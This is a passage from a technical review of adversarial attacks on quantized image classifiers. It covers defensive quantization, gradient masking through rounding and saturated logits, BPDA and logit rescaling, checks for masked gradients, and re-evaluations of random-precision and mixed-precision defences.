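DQ also raised accuracy on clean images, from 42.0% to 95.8% with 1-bit activations, which matches full precision. Lin and colleagues think the penalty narrows the range of the activations, so fewer of them hit the clipping limit. They tested this at 4 bits by clipping a ResNet's activations at 1 instead of 6. With ordinary quantized training, the lower limit reduced accuracy from 94.41% to 93.49%, even though the network could in principle cancel its effect by dividing the batch-normalisation scale by 6 and multiplying the next layer's weights by 6. With DQ, accuracy was 95.09% with a limit of 6 and 95.14% with a limit of 1.

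### Stronger attacks and adversarial training

For their remaining tests, Lin and colleagues used 1-bit activations and β = 0.002. They chose that strength because the accuracy of a 4-bit network under attack peaked there and declined slowly at higher values. They also combined DQ with adversarial training, using either PGD or R+FGSM, which takes a random step of half the budget and then an FGSM step with the other half. During training they varied the budget between 0 and 16 pixel levels so that the network wouldn't adapt to a single value.

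The PGD attack was a weak test. It moved each pixel by one level per step and took only 10 steps at ε = 8 and two at ε = 2. At ε = 8, if the random starting point is uniform within the budget, three in eight pixels start too far from the opposite limit to reach it in 10 steps.

The CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8 follow. For the transfer columns, Lin and colleagues computed the adversarial inputs on a separately trained VGG-16.

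| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD | FGSM, transfer | PGD, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 39% | 1% | 63% | 64% |
| Ordinary + DQ | 95.9% | 53% | 4% | 59% | 50% |
| R+FGSM | 91.6% | 52% | 43% | 89% | 91% |
| R+FGSM + DQ | 94.0% | 63% | 50% | 91% | 92% |
| PGD | 86.6% | 46% | 44% | 83% | 83% |
| PGD + DQ | 87.5% | 53% | 50% | 86% | 86% |

Without adversarial training, a network with DQ classifies 53% of images correctly under FGSM, which takes one large step, and 4% under PGD, which takes ten small ones. DQ alone therefore doesn't defend against an attacker with access to the network, and the gains in the previous table, all measured with FGSM, are little evidence of protection against one. Adding the rounding and smoothing filters of Xu and colleagues didn't change this, and accuracy under PGD was 2% with the filters alone and 6% with the filters and DQ together.

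The 4% also gives some reason to doubt that the Lipschitz bound holds. If the network had a constant of 1, PGD could succeed only on images whose top two logits differ by 2.46 or less. Either nearly all images have differences that small, or the network still amplifies perturbations considerably. Lin and colleagues' figures aren't enough to determine which, but the gaps in the penalty make the second explanation plausible.

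Adding DQ to adversarial training raises accuracy under PGD from 44% to 50% with PGD training and from 43% to 50% with R+FGSM training. Clean accuracy also rises in both cases. This is the best evidence for the method, because the gain holds under a multi-step attack. But the rows without DQ appear to be full-precision networks, since the first of them repeats the full-precision figures from the earlier experiment. The rows with DQ combine the penalty, the averaged residual branches and 1-bit rounding, so the table can't show whether rounding contributes to the gain.

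The final 50% may also be too high, since the test used 10 steps and the fast training method mentioned earlier lost about nine points between 50-step PGD and AutoAttack. The R+FGSM result, 94.0% clean accuracy and 50% under PGD, deserves the most caution because training used only a single attack step, which risks the collapse described earlier.

On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, Lin and colleagues used a smaller Wide ResNet with 16 layers. At ε = 8, DQ again raised accuracy under PGD, from 5% to 10% with ordinary training and from 30% to 47% with R+FGSM training. At ε = 16, it raised accuracy from 6% to 17% with R+FGSM training, but with ordinary training accuracy was 0% with or without DQ.

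### Are the gradients masked?

Lin and colleagues claim that DQ doesn't suffer from gradient masking. They argue that masking inflates accuracy only under white-box attacks, so a defence that masks gradients should show no matching gain when the adversarial inputs come from another network. They transferred adversarial inputs from the VGG-16 to Wide ResNets at several bit widths and report the same trend as in the white-box tests. Ordinary quantization lowered accuracy, and DQ restored it, most clearly at 1 bit.

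Most of the later results agree. With R+FGSM training on SVHN, DQ raised accuracy under transferred PGD from 83% to 89% at ε = 8, and from 72% to 84% at ε = 16. On CIFAR-10, with either form of adversarial training, it added one to three percentage points at ε = 8 under both transferred attacks.

The exception is ordinary training on CIFAR-10, where DQ lowered accuracy under transferred PGD from 64% to 50% at ε = 8, and from 42% to 27% at ε = 16. Across two attacks at three budgets, five of this network's six transfer results got worse and one improved. Lin and colleagues nevertheless write that DQ "consistently improves the black-box robustness", which isn't true of this network. White-box accuracy under FGSM rose by 14 points while accuracy under transferred PGD fell by 14, and their test was meant to detect this kind of disagreement.

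DQ may simply have made the Wide ResNet more like the VGG-16, which could explain this result because transfer attacks work better between similar networks. White-box PGD also reduces the Wide ResNet's accuracy to 4%, whereas severe masking would have kept it high, so the network's gradients clearly still lead an attacker to adversarial inputs.

The FGSM figure, however, does look inflated. At ε = 16, the DQ network classified 42% of images correctly under white-box FGSM but only 40% under FGSM inputs transferred from the VGG-16, so an attacker would have done slightly better with another network's gradients than with the target's own. For the ordinary network, white-box FGSM was the stronger attack, with accuracy at 29% compared with 36% under transfer. Most likely, DQ makes a single long gradient step less reliable without removing the information that many short steps can use.

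The check would barely reveal a weakness in the adversarially trained networks, because transferred PGD at ε = 8 lowers the PGD-trained network's accuracy only from 86.6% to 83%. White-box attacks were far stronger, which rules out gross masking but not a partial effect of the STE. The STE's gradient ignores the rounding and should be least accurate at 1 bit, where the rounding steps are widest. A black-box attack that queries the DQ network itself, or an attack with a better substitute for the rounding gradient, would be a more informative test.

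### Attempts to reproduce the method

Two groups have published attempts to use DQ, and neither fully confirmed its benefits. Song, Fallon and Li (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks*, tried to replicate it and wrote that the results were "not as good as expected or reported". They reproduced the finding that ordinary quantized networks are easier to fool. They gave no figures for DQ and left it out of their comparisons, so readers can't tell how much worse its results were.

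Lin and colleagues also found that the penalty required too much computation in deep, wide networks, whereas Cisse and colleagues had called the computation added by their orthogonality correction negligible for convolutional networks. The order of multiplication could explain the difference. Lin and colleagues wrote the penalty in terms of WᵀW. Implemented literally, this takes about 21 billion multiplications for a 640-by-5,760 matrix, roughly 70% of what the layer's own convolution needs for a batch of 128 images. Computing WWᵀ instead takes a ninth as many and gives the same gradient.

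Alizadeh and colleagues tested whether the DQ penalty prepares a network for rounding after training, with no attacker involved. Unlike Lin and colleagues, they rounded the weights as well as the activations. With 8-bit weights and 4-bit activations, the penalty raised the CIFAR-10 accuracy of a VGG-like network from 79.10% to 86.30%. For a ResNet-18 it lowered accuracy from 85.51% to 83.31%, and on ImageNet it lowered accuracy at every precision they tried. Before rounding, it lowered accuracy by about one point on both CIFAR-10 networks, whereas Lin and colleagues had found a gain of about one point.

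They attribute this to the penalty being too strict. It pulls every singular value towards 1, with a force that grows steeply for large values, and this probably interferes with training. Penalising the gradient itself worked better. They reasoned that rounding changes each weight or activation by at most a fixed amount, so the worst first-order change in the loss is that amount times the sum of the absolute gradients. The same calculation leads to FGSM. Penalising this sum gave 89.74% on the VGG-like network and 88.70% on the ResNet-18 in the same setting.

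This counts against the claim that DQ makes quantization easier in general, but it doesn't directly test the robustness claim. Lin and colleagues' figures are still the main evidence for that.

### Rounding the weights as well

Engineers who want a small model have to round the weights, and that introduces an error DQ was not designed to control. Song, Fallon and Li wrote out what happens in one layer. If rounding changes the weights from W to W + ΔW and the attacker changes the input from x to x + Δx, the output changes by

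WΔx + ΔWx + ΔWΔx

The first term is the error caused by the attack, and the second is the rounding error, which is present even on clean images. They dropped the third term as small. To measure the second term independently of the input, they used the largest singular value of ΔW, which is the Lipschitz constant of the rounding error. A value above 1 means the error can be larger than the layer's input.

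They found that rounding the weights reduces accuracy much more in adversarially trained networks than in ordinary ones. With 3-bit weights, the clean accuracy of a PGD-trained MNIST network fell from 98.40% to 42.69%, and its accuracy under PGD fell from 97.77% to 33.78%. An ordinary network lost only 0.2 points on clean digits. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the PGD-trained network fell from 87.27% to 19.84%, and the ordinary one from 95.00% to 47.92%. Using 2-bit activations did much less harm to Lin and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-18, but that network was trained with the rounding in place.

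The singular values only partly explain the damage. In the last layer of the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, the largest singular value of ΔW was above 2, higher than in the other networks. In the other layers that Song and colleagues measured, the highest values were in a network trained with feedback learning, a method that adds training examples to widen the margins around the decision boundary. Yet that network lost the least accuracy from rounding, falling from 93.77% to 90.14%. Song and colleagues concluded that the last layers matter most, though they drew this conclusion after seeing the results.

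Their final method adds a logarithmic mapping to the last layers, which they acknowledge is gradient masking. It raised the white-box PGD accuracy of the 3-bit feedback-learning network from 5.9% to 86.9%. But accuracy on weak FGSM inputs transferred from another network fell from 60.30% to 59.65%, so the mapping made the attacker's gradients useless while leaving the network about as easy to fool as before.

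A year later, Song, Ranjan and Li (2021), in *Layer-wise Adversarial-aware Quantization*, turned the analysis into a rule for choosing how to round. With W_q for the rounded weights W + ΔW, the three terms above combine exactly into two:

W_qΔx + ΔWx

The norm of W_q limits how much the layer amplifies the attacker's change, and the norm of ΔW limits the rounding error. The algorithm works layer by layer, picking a bit width and quantizer type that keep both norms within set thresholds, so a sensitive layer can keep more bits than the others. The method was tested on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

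The thresholds are set by hand, and the guarantee they can provide is limited because the layers' amplification factors multiply. If a layer's original weights have a norm of 1 and rounding adds an error with a norm of 0.2, the rounded layer can amplify a perturbation by a factor of up to 1.2. Over 28 layers that again allows a factor of 165, so a useful guarantee for a deep network would need a much smaller rounding error in almost every layer.

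## Hidden gradients in quantized networks and how to detect them

A network can score well under PGD because few adversarial inputs exist near its test images, or because PGD can't find them. Song, Fallon and Li knew that their logarithmic mapping worked by keeping PGD from finding adversarial inputs, but quantization can mask gradients without anyone noticing.

### Three kinds of masked gradient

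*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 that were claimed to be robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on gradient masking. New attacks defeated six of these completely and the other partly. One of the six was thermometer encoding. Without adversarial training, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0% under attack with perturbations of about 8/255.

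Athalye and colleagues sorted useless gradients into three kinds. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defence contains an operation with no usable derivative or the arithmetic is unstable. Stochastic gradients change between runs because the defence makes random choices, so a single run gives a poor estimate of the gradient. Vanishing and exploding gradients shrink towards zero or become extremely large as backpropagation multiplies derivatives through a very long computation.

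Quantization can hide gradients in three ways. Ordinary rounding shatters the gradient, random rounding also makes it stochastic, and very large logits or saturated activations make it vanish.

An attacker can work around each kind of hidden gradient. Against a randomised defence, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, a technique known as expectation over transformation. This works because the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients. Some defences clean the image with a long optimisation loop through which gradients vanish or explode. The attacker can restrict the search to images that the loop leaves unchanged, and so leave the loop out of the gradient computation. For shattered gradients, the attacker needs a substitute derivative.

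### Attacking through the rounding step

Because rounding has zero derivative almost everywhere, a single fully rounded layer makes the whole input gradient zero. An attack that follows this gradient never changes the image, so the measured robust accuracy is close to the clean accuracy.

The straight-through estimator gives the attacker a non-zero gradient, but it is the gradient of a different function from the one the network computes. *StableQAT* (2026), a paper on training networks with very few bits, describes this mismatch as substantial and most harmful at the lowest bit widths.

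The substitute gradient from the straight-through estimator (STE) can point the wrong way. Suppose a 1-bit activation has levels 0 and 6 and currently holds 2.9, which rounds to 0, and the loss depends on the rounded value q as L(q) = 12 + 4q − q². The slope at q = 0 is 4, so an attacker who uses the STE increases the activation to raise the loss. Once the activation passes 3, however, q jumps to 6 and the loss falls from 12 to 0. If the levels were 0.4 apart, crossing the first boundary would move q from 0 to 0.4 and raise the loss to 13.44.

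Athalye and colleagues introduced BPDA, the generalisation of the STE that Chen and colleagues used against rounded pixels. It keeps the real rounding in the forward pass and uses a smooth substitute only in the backward pass. They found that using the substitute in both passes was many times less effective against thermometer encoding and didn't work at all against another defence.

Each BPDA gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps for the errors to average out. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps in their attacks, while Lin and colleagues used only 10 to attack through the 1-bit rounding of defensive quantization.

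### Saturated logits

Gradients can also vanish in the loss. When a network is very confident, its input gradient Jᵀ(p − e) is close to zero even if J is large. Gupta and Ajanthan (2022) call the factor p − e the error signal in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*.

Take a network with two classes, and suppose that the correct logit leads by 30. The probability of the wrong class is

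1 / (1 + e³⁰) ≈ 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁴

and both entries of the error signal have this size. Now multiply both logits by 0.1. The gap shrinks to 3, and the probability of the wrong class becomes

1 / (1 + e³) ≈ 0.047

Scaling the logits does not change which one is larger, so the network makes the same prediction on every input. Scaling makes the Jacobian ten times smaller but the full input gradient about 50 billion times larger.

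FGSM and PGD in the ℓ∞ norm use only the sign of the gradient, so in exact arithmetic a tiny gradient would work as well as a large one. But computers usually store these numbers in 32-bit floating point, which has no values between about 1 − 6 × 10⁻⁸ and 1. Once the logit gap exceeds about 17, the probability of the correct class rounds to exactly 1 and its entry in the error signal becomes 0. Beyond a gap of about 100, the probability of the wrong class also rounds to 0, leaving the attacker with no gradient.

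The scaling factor can also be too small. As it approaches 0, so does the rescaled Jacobian, and the softmax gives every class nearly the same probability. With ten classes, the attack then pushes about equally towards all nine wrong classes instead of towards the nearest one.

Gupta and Ajanthan proposed two ways to choose the factor. The simpler one measures the average singular value of J on 100 test images and takes its inverse, so that the rescaled Jacobian neither enlarges nor shrinks signals on average. It then lowers the factor where necessary to keep the probability of the correct class below 0.99. The other method tries 100 factors for each image and keeps the one for which the input gradient changes fastest around that image. Both methods add little computation to PGD.

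### Binary networks under rescaled attacks

Gupta and Ajanthan tested networks whose weights are all −1 or 1, including those in the first and last layers. Some of the networks also had binary activations. They attacked the networks on CIFAR-10 with 20-step PGD at ε = 8 and with Square Attack, the black-box part of AutoAttack. The rescaled results below use the simpler method of choosing the factor.

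| Network | Clean | PGD | PGD, 20 restarts | Square Attack | Rescaled PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, full precision | 94.46% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.55% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, binary weights | 93.18% | 26.98% | 17.91% | 0.41% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, binary weights and activations | 87.67% | 8.57% | 1.94% | 21.45% | 0.03% |
| VGG-16, binary weights | 91.53% | 47.32% | 38.49% | 1.98% | 0.00% |
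| VGG-16, binary weights and activations | 89.69% | 78.01% | 59.26% | 16.67% | 0.01% |

Under plain PGD, the ResNet-18 with binary weights appears to resist attack on more than a quarter of the images. Rescaling the logits changes neither its predictions nor the attack budget, yet accuracy under attack falls to zero, so all of the apparent robustness came from gradient masking. The fully binary VGG-16 seems more robust than any network on the RobustBench leaderboard until its logits are rescaled.

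The difference between the ResNet-18 with binary weights and the full-precision network lay in how often the gradient was exactly zero. Small error signals alone don't explain it, since their average length was 0.006 with binary weights and 0.009 at full precision, where PGD fooled the network every time. Replacing each of the 3,072 entries of an input gradient with its sign gives a vector of length about 55 if no entry is zero. Over 500 images, this length averaged 55.5 for the full-precision network and 43.9 for the binary-weight network. If each image's gradient was zero either everywhere or nowhere, PGD had no gradient to follow on about one image in five.

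The average singular value of the Jacobian was 35.3 in the binary-weight network and 8.1 in the full-precision one. The binary-weight network was therefore more sensitive to its input, and its gradients vanished because its logits were so large.

The ResNet-18 with binary activations had no such zeros, so rescaling must have helped the attack in another way. The scaling factor also changes how the softmax divides its weight among the nine wrong classes, which alters the direction of the gradient. A loss built from logits instead of probabilities also helped the attack. With AutoAttack's ratio of logit differences as the loss, PGD reduced accuracy to 0.00% on the ResNet-18 with binary weights and to 4.57% on the one with binary activations.

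Gupta and Ajanthan found no gradient masking on ImageNet, where plain FGSM and PGD fooled the binary networks completely. Binary networks trained for ImageNet keep their first and last layers at full precision and multiply each layer's output by a scale factor, which probably keeps the logits moderate.

Rescaling made little difference after adversarial training. A PGD-trained ResNet-18 with binary weights had an accuracy of 41.34% under plain PGD and 40.67% under the stronger rescaled attack. The corresponding full-precision network had accuracies of 48.73% and 47.17%, so binary weights lowered accuracy under the rescaled attack by 6.5 points.

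A fixed factor of 0.1 would have misled an evaluator here, because it weakened an attack that already worked and so raised the PGD-trained binary network's accuracy from 41.34% to 54.22%. The error signal in an adversarially trained network averaged 0.23, so it was not saturated.

### Which attacks fail on rounded activations

Bernhard and colleagues compared five attacks (FGSM, BIM, Carlini–Wagner, SPSA and ZOO) on CIFAR-10 networks with quantized weights only and with quantized weights and activations. BIM is PGD without the random start. SPSA and ZOO estimate gradients from the network's outputs. FGSM, BIM and SPSA had a perturbation limit of about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Carlini–Wagner and ZOO had no fixed limit.

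| Attack | Full precision | 1-bit weights | 1-bit weights and activations | 2-bit weights and activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 88% | 79% | 87% |
| FGSM | 12% | 11% | 66% | 19% |
| BIM | 7% | 7% | 66% | 6% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 3% | 5% | 11% | 6% |
| SPSA | 0% | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| ZOO | 0% | 0% | 56% | 83% |

With 1-bit activations, FGSM and BIM fooled the network on few images and Carlini–Wagner fooled it on most. Part of that difference could come from Carlini–Wagner's larger perturbations, in which the largest change to any pixel averaged 0.08. But SPSA had the same budget as BIM and lowered accuracy to 16%. Therefore, for at least half of the test images, there were adversarial inputs within the budget that BIM failed to find.

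Bernhard and colleagues credit the straight-through estimator (STE) for the success of the Carlini–Wagner attack, but that can't be the whole explanation, because BIM backpropagates through the same rounded layers. A saturated softmax may have contributed to the failures of FGSM and BIM, since both use the cross-entropy loss, while Carlini–Wagner and SPSA use the margin between logits.

ZOO failed for a different reason. It estimates the slope by changing one pixel by a small amount h in each direction and dividing the difference in the output by 2h, which works well in a smooth network. With rounded activations, the two changes usually leave every activation at the same level, so the estimate is 0. Occasionally one of them pushes an activation over a boundary, and dividing the resulting jump by 2h makes the estimate very large. SPSA is less sensitive to the rounding because it changes all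 pixels at once and combines many noisy measurements.

ZOO's few successes support this explanation. Its successful perturbations had an average ℓ2 length of 0.13 on the 2-bit network, compared with 0.72 at full precision, so the attack apparently succeeded there mainly on images already close to a decision boundary.

Quantizing only the weights changed almost nothing, even at 1 bit. The weights stay fixed while the attacker varies the image, so the output is still a continuous function of the input. Finite differences therefore work, and backpropagation through the activations needs no straight-through estimator (STE).

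That result seems to conflict with the masking Gupta and Ajanthan found in networks with binary weights. The results probably differ because Bernhard and colleagues left the first and last layers at full precision, and the logits in their networks had almost the same variance with and without weight quantization. Weight quantization therefore seems to mask gradients only when it inflates the logits, whereas activation quantization adds steps to the function itself.

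### Testing for masking

A method by Rakin, Yi and colleagues (2018), in *Defend Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples*, shows what several of the usual tests can reveal. They combined PGD training with passing each activation through the tanh function, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, and rounding the result to a few levels. The rounding thresholds are evenly spaced in the fixed version, while training adjusts them in the dynamic version.

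On CIFAR-10 with perturbations of about 8/255, Rakin and colleagues reported that accuracy under PGD rose from 48.70% at full precision to 70.51% with fixed 2-bit activations and 79.83% with dynamic ones. The last figure is higher than the current AutoAttack record of 75.28%.

#### Black-box against white-box attacks

A white-box attacker can also run every black-box attack, so white-box attacks should lower accuracy at least as much as black-box attacks do. If a black-box attack lowers accuracy more, the white-box attack is failing to find some adversarial inputs.

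Lin and colleagues rebuilt the fixed 2-bit network and ran this test. The comparison networks are the two PGD-trained ResNet-18s described earlier, and the black-box inputs come from a VGG-16.

| Activations | Clean | White-box PGD | Black-box transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 83.47% | 50.51% | 65.58% |
| 2-bit tanh | 81.60% | 71.03% | 61.57% |
| 2-bit ReLU6 | 78.97% | 48.90% | 59.44% |

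The tanh network's 71.03% accuracy under white-box PGD matches the original claim. But inputs transferred from VGG-16 lowered its accuracy to 61.57%, so white-box PGD failed to find adversarial inputs that existed for at least 9.5% of the images. The network's robust accuracy is therefore at most 61.57%, and probably much lower, since white-box PGD reduced the full-precision network's accuracy by 15 points more than the transfer attack did. The tanh network was also four points less accurate than the full-precision network on the same transferred inputs.

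The ReLU6 network used equally coarse rounding and passed the test, so Lin and colleagues blamed the tanh function. Its derivative is 1 − tanh²(x), which is 1 at x = 0 but only about 0.01 at x = 3. Ten layers with activations around 3 would multiply the gradient by roughly 10⁻²⁰. Adversarial training with PGD may encourage such activations, because pushing them into the flat parts of tanh disables the attack that generates the training images.

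Training on FGSM inputs can mask gradients even without quantization. FGSM takes a single step from the image, and training can curve the loss surface so that this step is harmless. When Lin and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet this way, its accuracy was 94.55% on clean images and 94.18% under white-box FGSM, but 51.65% under FGSM inputs transferred from VGG-16. With R+FGSM training, the white-box attack was stronger than the transferred one, as is normal, with accuracies of 51.65% and 87.39% respectively.

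The figure 51.65% appears twice in those results. Other results in the paper agree with its use for R+FGSM, so the transfer figure for FGSM training may be a copying error. The masking is clear even without the transfer figure, because an attack that removes more than half of an ordinary network's accuracy lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points here.

#### Iterative against one-step attacks

PGD can adjust its direction after every step, so it should lower accuracy at least as much as FGSM with the same budget. If FGSM lowers accuracy more, PGD is probably stuck.

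The dynamic 2-bit network of Rakin and colleagues fails this test because its accuracy is higher under PGD (79.83%) than under FGSM (76.37%). They noticed that FGSM was the stronger attack but didn't treat this as a warning. The fixed 2-bit version passes narrowly, with 70.51% under PGD and 71.8% under FGSM, although the transfer test shows that it masks its gradients too. The size of the gap is more informative than its sign, as PGD lowers this network's accuracy by only 1.3 points more than FGSM does, compared with more than nine points at full precision.

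#### More steps and more restarts

As an evaluator adds PGD steps, accuracy under attack should fall and then level off. If it is still falling at the highest step count tested, the attack used too few steps. Flat accuracy is harder to interpret, because it occurs both when PGD has found all the adversarial examples it can and when it has no gradient to follow.

Restarts help distinguish real robustness from hidden gradients, since each starts at a new random point where the gradient may be usable. Gupta and Ajanthan found that extra steps didn't help against the binary networks, but 20 restarts lowered the accuracy of the binary-weight ResNet-18 from 26.98% to 17.91%. Neither change brought the measured accuracy close to its true value of zero. Rakin and colleagues used seven steps on CIFAR-10, which is few for an attack through 2-bit rounding.

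#### Very large budgets

Accuracy should keep falling as the budget grows. With a budget of 128 on the 0–255 scale, the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can then do better than chance. An attack that still fails at such a budget is broken, so its results at smaller budgets are not evidence of robustness.

The Carlini–Wagner attack has no fixed limit on perturbation size, so it should eventually succeed on every image. Rakin and colleagues reported a success rate of 0% against their PGD-trained networks and counted this as a successful defence. They reported the same 0% for the network with full-precision activations, although PGD with a small perturbation budget fooled it on about half of the images. The Carlini–Wagner attack must therefore have run too briefly or with unsuitable settings, and the 0% isn't evidence of robustness for any of the networks.

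A network with masked gradients can still pass the test of whether accuracy falls normally as the attack budget grows. The binary-weight ResNet-18 passed it but failed other tests. Gupta and Ajanthan attribute this to PGD's random first step, which gets longer with the budget and can move the image away from the point where the gradient vanishes.

#### Gradient-free attacks

An attack that doesn't use gradients should do worse than PGD, because it has less information. If it does better, the problem is in the gradients. Square Attack revealed this problem in the binary-weight ResNet-18, whose accuracy was 0.41% under Square Attack and 26.98% under PGD. Athalye and colleagues also suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the perturbation budget. If any of these points is adversarial where PGD found no adversarial input, something is wrong with PGD.

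The choice of attack matters when testing quantized networks. ZOO succeeded on 81.75% of images against the full-precision network of Rakin and colleagues, but on none against their quantized tanh networks. They took this as further support for the defence, although they also wrote that the rounding prevented ZOO from approximating the gradient. ZOO's failure is weak evidence of robustness, since the 2-bit network of Bernhard and colleagues had 83% accuracy under ZOO but 0% under SPSA.

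#### Transfer from a full-precision copy

The last test uses a copy of the network with the same structure and training data but without the rounding. The attacker computes adversarial inputs on the copy, where the gradients are accurate, and submits them to the quantized network. If they work better than a direct attack, the rounding or the logits are hiding the gradient. Gupta and Ajanthan ran this test on binary networks and found that inputs computed on the copies worked better than the direct attack.

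Rakin and colleagues generated adversarial inputs on full-precision substitute networks with different architectures. Inputs from a VGG-16 lowered the accuracy of a dynamic 2-bit network to 60.46%, about 19 points below its accuracy under white-box attack. With inputs from AlexNet, an older and simpler network, accuracy was 82.11%, so a test using only AlexNet would not have revealed the problem.

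Sources disagree about how well adversarial inputs transfer to quantized networks. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) describes transfer as an easy way around masked gradients and says it often works better on quantized networks than on full-precision ones. The two quantized networks in the retest by Lin and colleagues fit this description. But Bernhard and colleagues found that inputs transferred poorly between full-precision networks and 1- to 4-bit ones, and between networks of different bit widths. They suggest that perturbations often disappear because the target network rounds the clean and attacked activations to the same level. Carlini–Wagner inputs transferred better when the attacker required a wide margin for the wrong class, but the perturbations were larger. The wide margin didn't help with 1-bit networks.

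Rounding to 8 bits is too fine to distort the gradients much. Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, tested small networks that classify brain recordings by the movement a person is imagining. With 8-bit rounding added after training, one network had 22.57% accuracy under direct PGD and 22.78% under adversarial inputs made using its full-precision copy. The two networks' input gradients had a cosine similarity of 0.998, where 1 means they point in the same direction. In a pilot run, accuracy was the same under attacks of 10, 20 and 50 steps. These results suggest that the gradients were reliable.

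### What passing the tests doesn't prove

A network with sound gradients can still be vulnerable to attack. PGD removed more than half of the 57.42% clean accuracy of the 8-bit network that Rehman and Shafique tested. Passing the tests for hidden gradients only makes the measured robustness more believable.

The figure can still be too high, and Athalye and colleagues warn that their warning signs may not cover every case of masking. On the ResNet-18 with binary weights and activations, plain PGD did better than FGSM and Square Attack, as it should. The network's accuracy under plain PGD was 8.57%, but rescaling reduced it to 0.03%. The comparisons with one-step and gradient-free attacks did not reveal the problem, though twenty restarts would have.

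An error of that size would matter for defensive quantization, which improved adversarially trained networks by only six or seven points. Those networks are less likely to have saturated logits, but it would still be worth testing them with rescaled logits, a logit-based loss and many restarts.

A network that passes every test for gradient masking may still be less robust than measured. Athalye and colleagues found no masking in the PGD-trained network of Madry and colleagues, who had already run all of these tests, and measured its robust accuracy at 47%. AutoAttack later lowered the figure to 44.04%. A defender has to show that no attack can work, which requires a proof such as the one Chen and colleagues obtained for rounded MNIST digits.

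## Random precision, mixed precision and ordinary 8-bit networks

Lin and colleagues added their penalty because ordinary rounding had made their networks easier to fool. Other researchers have claimed that low precision protects a network without any penalty, especially if the rounding is random or the network combines several precisions. The 8-bit rounding engineers routinely use may also change robustness.

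### Random rounding

In *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017) trained small convolutional networks on MNIST. The hidden layers after the first layer had weights and activations of −1 or 1. In some networks, the weights of the third convolutional layer were random. Training keeps a real-valued weight w for each binary weight. For each prediction, a w between −1 and 1 is redrawn as 1 with probability (w + 1)/2 and as −1 otherwise, so a w of 0.6 gives a binary weight of 1 in 80% of predictions. An attacker therefore faces a slightly different network at each step.

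Galloway and colleagues attacked the networks with 100 iterations of the targeted ℓ2 Carlini–Wagner attack, which has to make the network mistake each digit for a particular other digit. The best random network kept 71% accuracy. The best full-precision network, which was adversarially trained, kept 1.8%, and almost all the others fell to zero.

They explained that an n-step attack in effect targets n different networks, so a direction that helps at one step may not help at the next. Expectation over transformation gets around this by averaging the gradient over many random draws. Suppose a pixel's gradient averages 1 over all possible draws, and a single draw adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 10. One draw then gives the right sign only 54% of the time. Averaging 400 draws cuts the noise's standard deviation to 0.5, and the sign is right about 98% of the time. The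 average network still has adversarial inputs, and the randomness only makes them harder to find.

Galloway and colleagues did not average their gradients, but a longer attack does some averaging because the errors of many small steps partly cancel. With 1,000 iterations, accuracy fell from 71% to 38%. Doubling and quadrupling the number of kernels also lowered accuracy after 100 iterations, to 57% and 46% respectively. A wider layer sums more random weights, so more of the noise cancels, which fits the view that the noise was disrupting the attack.

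A transfer attack avoids the noise. Galloway and colleagues trained a substitute network on the target's outputs and used it to compute FGSM inputs with perturbations of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. On these inputs, PGD-trained networks had 56% to 78% accuracy with random rounding and about 96% at full precision.

Their results for the widest networks, at the same budget and without random rounding or adversarial training, show how much a scale factor matters.

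| Network | White-box FGSM | FGSM, transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 17% | 73% |
| Binary | 78% | 39% |
| Binary, with a learned scale factor | 16% | 54% |

The plain binary network looks far more robust than the full-precision one until the attacker uses another network's gradients. In a narrower version of the binary network, Galloway and colleagues found that the logits were about four times as large as in the full-precision network and saturated the softmax. Scaling the hidden activations by a small factor removed the apparent robustness to FGSM.

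### Ensembles of different precisions

Sen, Raghunathan and Ravindran (2020) also believed that low-precision networks resist attack, and designed the *EMPIR* ensemble to recover the clean accuracy such networks lose. It combines one full-precision network with two low-precision ones, each trained from different random starting weights, and takes a majority vote on each image. For CIFAR-10, both low-precision networks had 2-bit activations, but one had 2-bit weights and the other 4-bit weights. Because low-precision networks need little computation and memory, the ensemble needed less than 25% more of each than a single full-precision network.

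To win the vote, an attacker has to find one perturbation that fools two of the three networks. Sen and colleagues computed the attack gradient by averaging over the networks that had voted for the winning class. For every attack except Carlini–Wagner, they allowed a large perturbation of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 25 pixel levels. Their CIFAR-10 results follow.

| Network | Clean | Carlini–Wagner | FGSM | BIM | PGD |
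|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 74.54% | 13.38% | 10.28% | 11.97% | 10.69% |
| EMPIR | 72.56% | 48.51% | 20.45% | 24.59% | 13.55% |
| PGD adversarial training | 73.55% | 12.62% | 12.45% | 10.97% | 8.52% |

Sen and colleagues reported an average gain of 15.2 points across the four attacks, but the gain under PGD was only 2.9 points. The PGD result matters more because an attacker can choose the strongest attack. More than half of the average gain comes from Carlini–Wagner, which doesn't limit the size of the perturbation and was probably stopped too early at 50 iterations. The comparison with adversarial training is also unconvincing, because the PGD-trained network did worse under PGD than the undefended one.

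In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr and colleagues attacked EMPIR again. They suspected masked gradients at first, but the code already contained a BPDA-style substitute for the rounding. They averaged the three networks' class probabilities and ran 100 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy loss of that average. They thought they might need a better loss, since the ensemble decides by vote rather than by averaging, but this attack reduced accuracy to 1.5% at a budget of 0.031, or 8/255.

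A budget of 0.1 allows every perturbation that 0.031 allows, so the ensemble's robust accuracy at 0.1 can't be above 1.5% either. Sen and colleagues' PGD attack therefore missed adversarial inputs for about 12% of the images.

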